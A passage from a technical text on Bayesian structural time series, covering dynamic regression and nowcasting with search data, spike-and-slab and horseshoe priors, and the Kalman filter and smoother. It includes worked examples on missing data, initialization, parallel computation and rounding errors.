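When the level can move, it can absorb slow changes in the target that the model would otherwise attribute to a slow-moving predictor. This is often a benefit, since any two series that rise over the same years look related if the level is fixed. It is a problem when the predictor actually drives the target.

When the coefficient can change over time, the regression usually accounts for more of the series and the trend for less. This is partly because $\beta_tx_t = \beta_t\bar x + \beta_t(x_t-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the predictor's average, and $\beta_t\bar x$ is a random walk, like the level. Subtracting the average from the predictor before fitting removes this overlap.

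### Having the predictors in time

A forecast for next month needs next month's value of every predictor. Some values are known in advance, such as the number of working days, a planned price or the dates of a promotion. Others need a separate forecast, as with temperature in the Victoria model. At 0.066 GW per degree, a standard error of 3 °C in the temperature forecast adds an error of about 0.2 GW to the demand forecast. The analyst can include this uncertainty by simulating a different temperature path for each simulated path of demand. A predictor that is harder to forecast than the target may not help, even if it fits the past well.

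In the remaining case, the predictor becomes available sooner than the target. Nowcasting means estimating a figure for the current or just completed period before its official release. For example, weekly US unemployment claims come out several days after the week ends, while counts of internet searches are available almost immediately. Inflation and gross domestic product (GDP) are also published after a delay, which can be up to seven weeks for inflation.

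People can also search months before they act, as Scott and Varian point out for vacations and house purchases. The analyst can then use past values of the predictor to make a true forecast.

### The spike-and-slab prior

An ordinary regression has no unique solution when it has more predictors than observations, as with Scott and Varian's search data. Even 100 candidate predictors allow more than $10^{30}$ subsets. A spike-and-slab prior treats the choice of subset as another unknown to estimate.

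Each of the $J$ candidate predictors has an inclusion indicator $I_j$, which is 1 if the predictor is in the model and 0 if its coefficient is exactly zero (the spike). If the analyst expects about $m$ predictors to matter, each indicator has prior probability $\pi = m/J$ of being 1. An analyst who knows that some candidates are more relevant can give them higher probabilities.

The slab is the prior for the coefficients that are not zero. Scott and Varian use a normal distribution,

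$$\beta_I \sim N\!\left(0,\; \sigma^2\left[\tfrac{\kappa}{n}X_I'X_I\right]^{-1}\right),$$

where $X_I$ holds the $n$ past values of each included predictor. The number $\kappa$ sets the weight of the prior: with $\kappa = 1$, it counts as much as one average observation. If there are more candidates than observations, the matrix in brackets may have no inverse, so the software averages it with its own diagonal. The noise variance needs a prior too, and the analyst can set it by guessing the regression's $R^2$, the share of variance it will explain. Scott and Varian (2013), in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, reduce the whole prior to four numbers: the expected model size $m$, the expected $R^2$, and a weight for the coefficients and for the noise variance.

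The posterior probability of each subset then depends on its fit and its size. With $\kappa = 1$ and 100 observations, each extra predictor multiplies a subset's probability by about 0.1, apart from the prior odds and any improvement in fit. With 100 candidates and an expected model size of 1, a predictor has an even chance of inclusion if it reduces the residual sum of squares by about 13%, given the trend and the predictors already in the model. Raising the expected size to 5 lowers this threshold to about 10%. The expected size therefore has only a mild influence, which strong evidence can easily outweigh.

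An MCMC sampler draws the indicators together with the coefficients, variances and states. A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the share of draws in which its indicator is 1. Each draw also produces a forecast from its own subset of predictors. Pooling these forecasts averages over models, so the user does not have to choose one subset.

A high inclusion probability means that a predictor adds information beyond the trend, the seasonal component and the other predictors, not just that it correlates strongly with the target. Scott and Varian modeled the monthly number of background checks on US gun buyers, starting with the 100 search queries that correlated best with it. "Bread" and "baking" were among the top ten by correlation, because the hunting season in many states starts around Thanksgiving. The model already has a seasonal component, and its best predictor by far was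 "gun stores", which ranked 36th by correlation. Adding "gun stores" cut the mean absolute error from 0.34 to 0.15, but this error was measured on the same data used to fit the model.

### The lasso and the horseshoe

The lasso, a widely used penalized regression, corresponds to a prior density on the coefficients proportional to $e^{-a\sum_j|\beta_j|}$. Many coefficients can be exactly zero at the posterior mode. But as Scott explains, this prior gives exact zeros no probability, so every coefficient is nonzero in every posterior draw. A Bayesian forecast averages over these draws, so it uses every candidate variable at least a little.

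The horseshoe prior comes closer to a spike and slab without using indicators. It gives each coefficient its own scale $\ell_j$ and all of them a common scale $\nu$:

$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\; \nu^2\ell_j^2), \qquad \ell_j \sim C^+(0,1).$$

$C^+(0,1)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, a distribution of positive numbers in which very large values are fairly common. A small $\nu$ pulls all coefficients toward zero, and a large $\ell_j$ lets an individual coefficient escape. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the estimate keeps the fraction

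$$\frac{n\nu^2\ell_j^2}{\sigma^2+n\nu^2\ell_j^2}$$

of its least-squares value. When $\nu\sqrt n = \sigma$, the prior density of this fraction peaks at 0 and at 1, with a dip in between that gives the prior its name. Most coefficients are thus either almost zero or almost untouched.

Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, show how to set $\nu$ from an expected model size $m$. They suggest a prior concentrated near

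$$\nu_0 = \frac{m}{J-m}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 100 candidates, 100 observations and five relevant predictors, $\nu_0$ is about $0.005\sigma$. A common default prior for $\nu$ is a half-Cauchy distribution with a median of 1. If $\sigma = 1$, then $\nu = 1$ implies that about 91 of the 100 coefficients are effectively nonzero, whereas most users intend only a few to be. The formula gives only a rough value for search queries because they are usually correlated.

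Piironen and Vehtari also propose a regularized horseshoe, which limits the largest coefficients by giving them a normal slab of finite width. This helps when the data contain little information about a coefficient, because the original horseshoe hardly restrains large values.

The main practical advantage of the horseshoe is that it works in general-purpose software. NUTS, the gradient-based sampler in Stan and PyMC, needs the slope of the log posterior, so it can sample the horseshoe's continuous scales but not an indicator that is either 0 or 1. The horseshoe can still be hard to sample. When a coefficient's scale is near zero, the coefficient has very little room to move, so the posterior narrows like a funnel, and steps that suit the wide part are too long for the narrow part. Piironen and Vehtari had such problems with the original horseshoe even in simple regressions.

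The horseshoe prior also doesn't set any coefficients exactly to zero, so it doesn't directly provide inclusion probabilities. Analysts who want them need an extra step that sets small coefficients in each draw to zero.

### Unemployment claims in the 2008–2009 recession

Scott and Varian's best-known application predicts weekly new claims for unemployment insurance in the United States, using data that starts in January 2004. The model has a local linear trend, 52 seasonal effects and a regression on search queries. The candidate predictors were the 100 queries that correlated best with the claims according to Google Correlate, which Google has since closed.

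With an expected model size of 3, only five queries had an inclusion probability above 0.1:

| Search query | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|
| unemployment office | 1.00 |
| filing for unemployment | 0.94 |
| idaho unemployment | 0.47 |
| sirius internet radio | 0.14 |
| sirius internet | 0.11 |

The first three make obvious sense. The other two concern a satellite radio company and are almost certainly coincidences, but their low probabilities give them little influence on the forecast.

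Scott later repeated the analysis with the ten queries that come with the bsts package. He compared a model without search data to two models with it, which had expected sizes of 1 and 5. With ten candidates, these sizes correspond to prior inclusion probabilities of 10% and 50%. "Unemployment office" had a high posterior inclusion probability in both models with search data. "Idaho unemployment" was the only other query with a high probability, and only in the model with the larger expected size.

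To judge the models, Scott added up their absolute one-step-ahead errors over time, which shows when each model did badly. Around the surge in claims near 2009, the cumulative error of the model without search data grew much faster than before. The errors of the two models with search data kept growing at about their earlier rate. Their curves overlapped, so the larger model's additional predictors did not improve accuracy. In calmer years the search data helped little, as Scott and Varian also found with their 100 queries. When nothing unusual is happening, last week's claims and the season already predict this week's claims well.

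These errors make the search data look somewhat better than they would have been in real use. Each one-step prediction uses only earlier claims for the state, but the coefficients come from the whole record, including the recession. Google Correlate also chose the queries by their correlation with claims over the full period. A forecaster in autumn 2008 would have had neither advantage. The study is good evidence that searches rose with claims, but it doesn't show how much a forecaster would have gained from them at the time.

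The same reservation applies to Scott and Varian's nowcasts of consumer sentiment. They report a mean absolute error of 4.5%, compared with 5.2% for a simple autoregression. This 14% improvement is modest, and they estimated the coefficients from all 100 months.

### Recessions and serial dependence

The trend can also change which predictors look important. Berge, Sinha and Smolyansky, in a 2016 analysis for the US Federal Reserve, asked which economic indicators show whether the country is currently in a recession. They averaged over regression models that treated each period as independent of the others. Scott got largely the same inclusion probabilities from a logistic regression with a spike-and-slab prior. He then added a local level:

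$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \mu_t + \beta'x_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of a recession at time $t$. The most important indicator stayed the same, but the inclusion probabilities of the others fell.

Recessions are rare and last for a while once they start. The estimated level $\mu_t$ was very high during recessions and very low outside them. Treating twelve consecutive months of recession as twelve separate pieces of evidence greatly overstates how much information the data contain about the indicators. In an ordinary regression, if the errors and the predictor both have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, 300 months contain about as much information about the coefficient as 31 independent observations. A model with a spike-and-slab prior keeps fewer predictors when the data contain less information.

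The lower probabilities don't prove that the other indicators are irrelevant, because a level that can jump between recession and expansion can explain some of the same variation as indicators that move slowly over the business cycle. In practice, a nowcaster also wouldn't know the recent values that the level depends on, because the National Bureau of Economic Research announces the dates of US recessions months late.

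### Nowcasting US GDP

Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, tested whether search data still help when ordinary economic indicators are also available. They nowcast quarterly growth in US real GDP using 37 Google Trends series, such as searches about bankruptcy, mortgages and hotels, and 15 economic and financial indicators. Each series supplied three predictors per quarter, one for each month. They updated the nowcast at 37 points in the data release calendar, so each model started a quarter with almost no current data and gradually received more.

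They also changed Scott and Varian's model in three ways:

- The variances of the trend's shocks can shrink to zero, so a component that isn't needed can stop moving.
- A new spike-and-slab prior estimates the inclusion probability $\pi$ from the data.
- A third version replaces the spike and slab with a horseshoe.

Before the pandemic, the new models had up to 40% lower root-mean-square errors than the original at some points in the quarter. The horseshoe models were 7–25% more accurate than the new spike-and-slab model, with the largest gains early in the quarter. The first release of search data, which came before any economic indicator for the quarter, also reduced the errors by 7–25%. Later releases improved the horseshoe's point forecasts only modestly and worsened the original model's.

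Better variable selection accounts for only part of the gain of up to 40%. The original model's priors keep the variances of the level and slope shocks away from zero. Kohns and Bhattacharjee found clear evidence for a moving level (a Bayes factor of 28.7) but weak evidence against a moving slope (0.42), so some of the original model's errors may come from a trend that moves too much.

The test was also not fully realistic, because Kohns and Bhattacharjee used the versions of the economic indicators available at each date but search data they downloaded in August 2021. They also considered the test period before the pandemic too short to check whether the forecast intervals had the right width.

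No version with normally distributed errors predicted the full collapse of GDP during the pandemic in the second quarter of 2020. Adding search data sharply lowered the bottom of the forecast interval, which would have been a useful warning. By the end of May, the interval from a version with heavy-tailed errors included the collapse, but that version's intervals were also very wide in ordinary times.

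A simulation helps explain why the horseshoe did well. Kohns and Bhattacharjee generated series with 150 observations and 300 candidate predictors. In the sparse case only five predictors mattered, and in the dense case about two thirds did. The table gives the range of errors in the estimated coefficients across four kinds of trend.

| Prior | Sparse case | Dense case |
|---|---|---|
| Original spike and slab | 0.020–0.021 | 0.567–0.795 |
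| New spike and slab | 0.035–0.038 | 0.415–0.421 |
| Horseshoe | 0.034–0.036 | 0.281–0.293 |

In the dense case, the horseshoe's errors are about 30% lower than those of the new spike and slab and roughly half those of the original. In the sparse case, the original does best and the horseshoe's errors are about 70% larger, although Kohns and Bhattacharjee call the differences very small. The original model had an advantage, though, because they gave it the true number of relevant predictors. So the choice of prior should depend on whether the analyst expects a few strong predictors or many weak ones. Economic data often look more like the dense case, with many weak predictors.

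### How the regression can go wrong

A flexible trend can absorb the effect of a slow predictor, as in the example with the even climb. The forecast for the next step may hardly suffer, but later forecasts will if the predictor changes direction and the model has given it a coefficient near zero. A tighter prior on the variance of the level and a longer record both help. Scott and Varian suggest estimating the variances from decades of the economic series alone and using the result as the prior for the shorter period that has search data.

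Correlated predictors split the inclusion probability. If two predictors are identical, the data can't favor either, and each appears in about half of the draws. A user who discards everything below 0.5 might then drop both. It is safer to check how often the draws include at least one predictor from a related group. In Scott and Varian's model of US retail sales, the candidates included 24 search categories about cars, and 61% of the draws used at least one of them.

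The choice of prior also affects how the model divides weight among correlated predictors. For GDP, Kohns and Bhattacharjee found that the spike and slab tended to pick one month of an indicator, such as the unemployment rate in the last month of the quarter, while the horseshoe spread weight over all three months of construction starts and of the money supply. The forecasts can be similar either way, so neither pattern reliably shows what drives the economy. With enough candidates, some will also fit by chance. In one version of the retail sales model, for example, the most important predictor was searches for scientific equipment.

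The relation between a predictor and the target can also change over time. More searches about investing were associated with lower consumer sentiment in Scott and Varian's data for 2004–2012, but with higher GDP growth in Kohns and Bhattacharjee's. The targets and periods differ, so this doesn't prove that the relation changed, but it shows that the meaning of a search term can't be taken for granted. Kohns and Bhattacharjee suspect that some terms predict turning points only in certain periods, but they had too few quarters of data to test this.

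A random-walk coefficient can follow a gradual change. For abrupt changes, *dsp* (Cho, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that gives the changes in each coefficient a horseshoe-like prior, similar to the one BASTION uses for the trend. Under this prior, large changes also tend to cluster in time. The package has its own samplers because the funnel that NUTS samples poorly would occur at every time step. Even with such a prior, only observations made after a break carry information about the new coefficient, so the first forecasts after the break still use the old one.

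## Computing the states and the likelihood

In the carbon dioxide example, the 13-number states for twenty years of monthly data contain 730 unknowns: 13 at the start and three new shocks in each of the 239 later months. The model has only four unknown variances. Given values for those four, a program can use the Kalman filter to calculate the distribution of all the states exactly, so only the variances remain to be estimated. The filter also produces the likelihood, which the program needs to compare one set of variances with another.

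### Integrating out the states

That number is the marginal likelihood of the parameters, the density of the data averaged over every possible path of the states:

$$p(y \mid \theta) = \int p(y \mid \alpha, \theta)\, p(\alpha \mid \theta)\, d\alpha .$$

Unlike most integrals over hundreds of unknowns, this one has a closed form, because each observation in a linear Gaussian model is a weighted sum of normal quantities: the starting state, the shocks and the noise. The whole series therefore has a multivariate normal distribution, and its density at the observed values is the exact marginal likelihood. The variances can't be integrated out in the same way because the observations don't depend on them linearly.

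A program could write down the $n \times n$ covariance matrix of the series and evaluate this density directly, but the work would grow with the cube of $n$. The filter gets the same answer by splitting the density into one-step forecasts,

$$p(y \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\theta),$$

and calculating one factor at a time.

Integrating out the states matters most when there are many series. In *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization*, Sørensen (2026) analyzes data from 125 people who reported their mood six times a day for 40 days. A single unobserved trait per person and occasion would add 30,000 unknowns, and sampling them all produces highly correlated draws. In Sørensen's simulations, integrating out such unknowns with the filter was sometimes orders of magnitude more efficient than sampling them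 and sometimes about equally efficient.

### Predict and update

Write $a_{t|t-1}$ and $P_{t|t-1}$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the state at time $t$ given the data up to $t-1$, and $a_{t|t}$ and $P_{t|t}$ for the same quantities once $y_t$ is known. The update step compares the new observation with its forecast:

$$v_t = y_t - Z_t'a_{t|t-1}, \qquad F_t = Z_t'P_{t|t-1}Z_t + \sigma^2, \qquad K_t = P_{t|t-1}Z_t / F_t,$$

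$$a_{t|t} = a_{t|t-1} + K_t v_t, \qquad P_{t|t} = P_{t|t-1} - K_t F_t K_t' .$$

$v_t$ is the forecast error and $F_t$ is its variance. The gain $K_t$ has one entry for each state, which sets how far that state moves per unit of forecast error. If a May reading at Mauna Loa is higher than forecast, the update raises the level, the slope and the May effect, each in proportion to its covariance with the observation.

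The predict step then moves the state forward by one period:

$$a_{t+1|t} = T_t a_{t|t}, \qquad P_{t+1|t} = T_t P_{t|t} T_t' + R_t Q_t R_t' .$$

Updating reduces uncertainty about the state and predicting usually increases it, because new shocks arrive. The log of the marginal likelihood is a by-product:

$$\log p(y \mid \theta) = -\tfrac12 \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log 2\pi + \log F_t + \frac{v_t^2}{F_t}\right).$$

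The last term penalizes errors that are large for the stated variance, and $\log F_t$ penalizes forecasts that are wider than necessary.

### Three observations by hand

This example uses the local level model with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$. The prediction for the first level is 10 with variance 1, and the observations are 12, 13 and 9.

| Step | Predicted level | Observation | Error $v_t$ | Variance $F_t$ | Gain $K_t$ | Updated level | Log likelihood |
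|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 11 | −2.27 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | −2.27 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −3 | 2 | 0.5 | 10.5 | −3.52 |

In the first row, the forecast variance is the state variance of 1 plus the noise variance of 1. Half of it comes from uncertainty about the level, so the gain is 0.5 and the level moves halfway to the observation. The update halves the state variance to 0.5, and the next shock adds 0.5, bringing it back to 1, so the variances and the gain are the same at every later step. The forecast for the second observation, a normal distribution with mean 11 and variance 2, will serve again as an example for scoring forecasts.

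The log likelihoods add up to −8.05. The direct route gives the same total. The three observations have means of 10 and the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 2.5 & 1.5\\ 1 & 1.5 & 3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is 8, the product of the three values of $F_t$.

The log-likelihood of −8.05 is useful mainly for comparison with the values the program computes under other variances. With $\tau^2 = 2$ and everything else unchanged, the log-likelihood is −7.54, so the data are about 1.7 times as likely when the level can move more. Three observations are too few to distinguish the two variances clearly, so the choice between them would depend largely on the prior.

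### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

The example was constructed so that the gain starts at its final value. From any other starting variance it converges there. Let $p\sigma^2$ be the predicted variance of the level. The gain is $K = p/(p+1)$, the updated variance is $K\sigma^2$, and the next predicted variance is $(K+q)\sigma^2$, with $q = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ as before. In the steady state $p = K + q$, which gives

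$$K^2 + qK - q = 0 .$$

The positive solution depends only on the ratio $q$ and equals the local level model's weight on the latest observation, given earlier. Multiplying both variances by 100 leaves the central forecast unchanged and makes the interval ten times wider.

With a constant gain, the filter becomes the recursion

$$a_{t+1|t} = (1-K)\,a_{t|t-1} + K y_t ,$$

which is exponential smoothing. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) expresses the gain as a memory length, $-1/\ln(1-K)$ steps, so a gain of 0.5 corresponds to a memory of 1.4 steps. In a real series, Helske (2016), in *KFAS*, the paper for an R package of that name, fitted a level with a constant drift to yearly alcohol-related deaths among Finns aged 40–49 from 1969 to 2007. The estimates were $\sigma^2 = 9.5$ and $\tau^2 = 4.3$ (deaths per 100,000, squared), which imply a steady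 gain of 0.48, close to the one in the example.

Exponential smoothing doesn't require a model of a moving level. In *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) obtain it as a special case by estimating a constant mean while discounting the log likelihood of older observations. The state-space version adds a variance for the level and for every forecast. The statsmodels library offers both forms. According to its *Time Series Analysis by State Space Methods*, the class that runs exponential smoothing through the Kalman filter can be slower but supplies forecast intervals based on normal errors, while the class that uses only the smoothing recursions has none.

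The link to ARIMA models follows from the forecast errors. Since $y_t = a_{t|t-1} + v_t$ and the predicted level changes by $Kv_t$, the difference between successive observations is

$$y_{t+1} - y_t = v_{t+1} - (1-K)\,v_t .$$

The errors $v_t$ are independent, so this is an ARIMA(0,1,1) process, in which the differenced series is a moving average of the current and previous errors. Its moving-average coefficient is $-(1-K)$, or −0.5 in the example. Some texts define the coefficient with the opposite sign and report it as +0.5. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) uses that convention and credits Muth with the first proof that exponential smoothing is optimal for this process.

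Not every ARIMA(0,1,1) model is equivalent to a local level model. ARIMA(0,1,1) allows coefficients from −1 to 1, which correspond to smoothing weights between 0 and 2. Weights above 1 make the influence of past observations alternate in sign (*Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy*, 2026), which no pair of variances in a local level model can produce. Successive differences in a local level model have a correlation of $-1/(q+2)$, which is −0.4 in the example and always lies between −0.5 and 0. If successive differences in a long series are clearly positively correlated, the local level model is therefore wrong for it, and the series may need a slope or an autoregressive component.

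### Past states in hindsight

The filter estimates each state from the data available at the time. For a forecast that is enough, since only the latest state matters. A user who wants to know when a trend turned should also use what happened afterwards. The Kalman smoother does this with a second pass that starts at the last observation and works backward:

$$a_{t|n} = a_{t|t} + G_t\,(a_{t+1|n} - a_{t+1|t}), \qquad G_t = P_{t|t}\,T_t'\,P_{t+1|t}^{-1},$$

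$$P_{t|n} = P_{t|t} + G_t\,(P_{t+1|n} - P_{t+1|t})\,G_t' .$$

If the next state turned out lower than predicted, the smoother also lowers its estimate of the present one. In the example, $G_t$ is 0.5. The last level stays at 10.5 because there are no later data. The second falls from 12 to $12 + 0.5\,(10.5 - 12) = 11.25$, and the first rises slightly from 11 to 11.125. The variance falls from 0.5 to 0.375 for the second level and to 0.344 for the first.

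An example by Posit, the company behind RStudio, shows the difference between filtered and smoothed states. It models the relation between IBM's monthly stock returns and the market's from 1978 to 1987, letting the coefficient change over time. An ordinary regression gives a single coefficient of 0.46. The smoothed coefficient shows a gradual trend over the decade, while the filtered one is far more uncertain in the early months, when it uses only a few observations. The plots of both coefficients understate the uncertainty, because the code averages the state variances over 50 draws of the parameters and leaves out how much the state means differ between draws. Smoothed states are unsuitable for judging past forecasts, because they use data from after the forecast date.

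The smoother gives a mean and a variance for each date, but not a plausible path. Drawing each level separately from its own distribution would produce a path that changes too much from one date to the next. In the example, the change from the second level to the third has a variance of 0.375 given the data, but separate draws would give it a variance of 0.875.

Simulation smoothing draws whole paths with the correct dependence between dates. One method, forward filtering and backward sampling, runs the filter and then draws the states in reverse order:

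1. Draw the last level from its filtered distribution, here normal with mean 10.5 and variance 0.5. Suppose the draw is 11.
2. Draw the second level given that value. Its mean is $12 + 0.5\,(11 - 12) = 11.5$ and its variance is $0.5 - 0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25$. Suppose the draw is 11.8.
3. Draw the first level given 11.8. Its mean is $11 + 0.5\,(11.8 - 11) = 11.4$, again with variance 0.25.

A Bayesian program draws new parameters before simulating each path of the states, so the paths reflect uncertainty about both the parameters and the states. Analysts can use the paths to estimate quantities that the separate variances for each period don't determine, such as the probability that the level peaked in the second period.

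Simulated paths also help when the data are not normal. For counts, the KFAS package repeats the filter and smoother until it finds a linear Gaussian model whose most probable states match those of the count model. It then draws paths from the Gaussian model and weights each one by the density of the counts under the count model divided by their density under the Gaussian model. Helske finds that the most probable values and the means of the states usually differ little for the distributions in the package, but the weights are still needed to correct the error that remains after the program converts the states back to counts.

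### Missing observations

When an observation is missing, the filter skips the update and goes to the next prediction. Suppose the 13 in the example were missing. After the first observation, the level is 11 with variance 0.5. Two predictions without an update raise the variance to 1 and then to 1.5. The forecast for the third observation is still 11, but with a variance of 2.5. The error is now −2, the gain rises to 0.6, and the updated level is 9.8. The gain is larger because an older estimate of the level gets less weight relative to new data.

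A missing date contributes nothing to the log likelihood, so the total is comparable only with totals for the same set of observed dates. The user doesn't have to fill the gap beforehand, and interpolating a value would make the filter understate the uncertainty, because it would treat that value as a measurement. Forecasting works the same way at the end of the series, where all further observations are missing. The smoother fills a gap afterward with estimates based on the observations before and after it.

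Irregularly spaced observations fit the same scheme if the user places them on a regular grid and treats the empty dates as missing. Sørensen warns that this becomes impractical when measurements can fall at any moment, since the grid must then be extremely fine. Skipping the update also assumes that a value's absence is unrelated to its size. A shop's recorded sales during a stockout violate that assumption, because high demand caused the gap.

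### Where the filter starts

The first update needs a mean and a variance for the first state. A stationary component starts from its long-run mean and variance, and for an autoregressive residual that mean is zero. A random walk has no long-run variance, so the level, slope and seasonal effects need some other starting point.

An ordinary prior is the natural choice for the starting state in a Bayesian model. PyMC's state-space module treats the starting mean and covariance as named parameters for which the user sets priors. An example in its documentation gives the starting means standard normal priors and the starting variances exponential priors with mean 1. Those priors suit data scaled to lie near zero. Carbon dioxide readings in parts per million are all in the hundreds, so the same priors would make the first observation almost impossible under the model and could badly distort the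 estimated variances.

The alternative is a diffuse start, which assumes almost nothing about the first state. A simple way to do this is to give that state a huge variance, such as $10^7$. The first gain is then almost 1, so the first observation becomes the level. In the example, the updated levels would be 12, 12.6 and 10.7 instead of 11, 12 and 10.5, and the gains would be 1, 0.6 and 0.52. The effect of the start mostly disappears after three observations. It lasts longer when the level moves slowly. With $q = 0.01$, the gain takes 16 observations to come within 10% of its final value of 0.095.

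A huge initial variance can cause rounding errors, and it adds an arbitrary constant to the log likelihood. With $10^7$, the first observation alone contributes about −9.0, which is larger in magnitude than the total from all three observations before. The constant hardly affects comparisons of variances within one model, but it distorts comparisons between models with different numbers of diffuse states, such as one and thirteen. Exact diffuse initialization, which KFAS uses, derives the limit algebraically as the variance goes to infinity. It replaces the divergent terms of the likelihood and needs special formulas for the first few steps, until the data have determined every diffuse state.

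Hughes, Wilkinson and Aslett (2026) show in *Efficient Bayesian Filtering and Inference for Integro-Difference Equation Models* that placing the vague prior one step before the first observation changes the log likelihood by a term that depends on the determinant of the transition matrix. For random-walk trends and sum-to-zero seasons, the determinant is 1 or −1, so the log likelihood stays the same. If the matrix contains unknown coefficients, the term favors some values over others for no good reason, so Hughes and colleagues put the prior on the state at the first observation.

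### What the calculation costs

The computation grows in proportion to the length of the series. *Parallel-in-Time Kalman Smoothing Using Orthogonal Transformations* (2025) notes that, in the general case, multiplying the covariance matrix by the transition matrix at each step takes work that grows with the cube of the number of states. Software can achieve the quadratic growth that Scott and Varian assume by exploiting the many zeros in a structural model's transition matrix, but general-purpose frameworks often don't do this.

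One reason to prefer compact seasonal components is that they take less computation and memory. For hourly data, a full weekly cycle needs 167 states, while separate hour-of-day and day-of-week effects need 29. Each step with 167 states takes about 190 times as much work as a step with 29 if the work grows with the cube of the number of states, or 33 times as much if it grows with the square. With 167 states, storing one covariance matrix per hour for the smoother takes about 2 gigabytes for a year of data.

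Fitting a model takes a lot of computation because an optimizer or sampler runs the whole filter hundreds or thousands of times. Once the model is fitted, adding a new observation takes little, because the last state and its covariance contain all the past information needed to forecast.

Gradient-based methods also need the derivative of the log likelihood. With automatic differentiation, the program records every operation of the filter and then works backward through the record to compute the derivative. This can be slow because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel. Each step consists of many operations on small matrices, and starting an operation can take longer than the arithmetic. The program must also keep the intermediate matrices from every step in memory.

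In *Speeding up backpropagation of gradients through the Kalman filter via closed-form expressions*, Parellier, Bonnabel and Barrau (2023) derived the backward pass by hand. On 1,440 time steps with six states, their method gave the same gradients as PyTorch's automatic differentiation and ran 38 times faster on an ordinary processor. Since both methods do a similar amount of arithmetic, most of the difference is probably overhead, and the factor would shrink with larger matrices. Writing the filter as a scan, an instruction that applies one compiled step repeatedly, also reduces overhead, though the steps still run one after another. Hughes and colleagues do this in JAX, a Python library for compiled and differentiable calculations.

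### Faster versions

The covariance matrices depend only on the parameters and on which dates are missing, not on the observed values. If the model's matrices are constant, the gain converges, as it did for the local level. A steady-state filter calculates the final gain once and uses it throughout, which removes the most computationally intensive part of every step. PyMC's documentation lists it as one of five filter types.

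The shortcut is only approximate near the start of the series, and it fails around gaps and in dynamic regressions, where $Z_t$ changes with the predictors. It is also unsuitable for components that never change, such as a fixed seasonal pattern. The steady gain for such a pattern is zero because uncertainty about it shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so a filter that used this gain from the first step would never estimate the pattern.

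A parallel scan processes many parts of the series at once. *Temporal Parallelization of Bayesian Smoothers* (2019) shows how to summarize a block of observations without knowing the state before it. For any state at the start of the block, the summary gives the distribution of the state at the end and the likelihood of the block's data. Two neighboring summaries combine into one of the same form, and the order of combining doesn't matter as long as the blocks stay in sequence. A processor with enough cores can therefore join all neighboring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 observations, ten rounds of joining cover the whole series, and about ten more compute the states at the intermediate dates.

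Särkkä and García-Fernández (2025), in *On The Performance of Prefix-Sum Parallel Kalman Filters and Smoothers on GPUs*, timed parallel Kalman filters on models with four states and up to a million time steps. The parallel filter was up to about 750 times faster than the sequential one on an Apple laptop's graphics processor and 500 times faster on an NVIDIA A100. These figures overstate the practical gain, because the sequential filter ran on a single core of the graphics processor, which is much slower than the main processor that most people would use. The parallel filter was also faster only on long series, so someone with 240 months of data gains little. The gain may be smaller for models with a large state, because the calculations within each step may already keep the processor busy. A retailer with thousands of short series can use the hardware better by filtering many of them at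 the same time.

### Rounding errors

The formula for $P_{t|t}$ subtracts one matrix from another that may be almost equal to it. In 32-bit arithmetic, which stores about seven significant digits, rounding can make the result wrong at the first step. If the starting variance is $10^8$ and the noise variance is 1, the sum $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, because neighboring 32-bit numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart. The gain becomes exactly 1 and the updated variance becomes 0, when it should be about 1. With several states, the result can be a covariance matrix that implies negative variances, which leaves the likelihood undefined.

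One remedy, the Joseph form, rewrites the update as a sum:

$$P_{t|t} = (I - K_tZ_t')\,P_{t|t-1}\,(I - K_tZ_t')' + \sigma^2 K_tK_t' .$$

It returns the correct variance of 1 in the example just given. A square-root filter stores a triangular matrix $U$ with $P = U'U$, so the implied variances can't be negative. An information filter stores the inverse of the covariance matrix, so a vague prior on the initial state becomes a value near zero, which causes no numerical problems.

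Hughes and colleagues ran these filters in 32-bit arithmetic and compared the log likelihoods with a 64-bit reference, using a model with 100 states and 1,000 observations at each of ten dates.

| Starting variance | Standard filter | Square-root filter | Information filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.3% | 0.035% | 0.0001% |
| $10^4$ | no result | 3.2% | 0.0002% |
| $10^6$ | no result | 13% | 0.0002% |
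| $10^8$ | no result | no result | 0.0002% |

The Joseph form was hardly more accurate than the standard filter at a starting variance of 100, so its success with a single state doesn't carry over to a model of this size. The information filter did best by far, but the version in the test needs an invertible covariance matrix for the shocks. The carbon dioxide model doesn't have one because ten of its thirteen states receive no shock.

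All the filters had low errors in 64-bit arithmetic, but several frameworks, including JAX, use 32-bit numbers by default. For a structural model of ordinary size, the simplest protection against numerical error is therefore to switch to 64-bit numbers, scale the data, and choose a starting variance that is large compared with the data but not extremely large.

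## Setting priors and fitting the parameters

The Kalman filter computes the likelihood for any set of variances, but the analyst still needs a prior for each variance and an algorithm that draws from the posterior. The variances need particular care because they determine how fast each component can change, and a few years of data often contain little information about them.

### Inverse-gamma and half-normal priors

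The traditional prior for a variance such as $\tau^2$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, with density

$$p(\tau^2) \propto (\tau^2)^{-a-1}\, e^{-b/\tau^2}.$$

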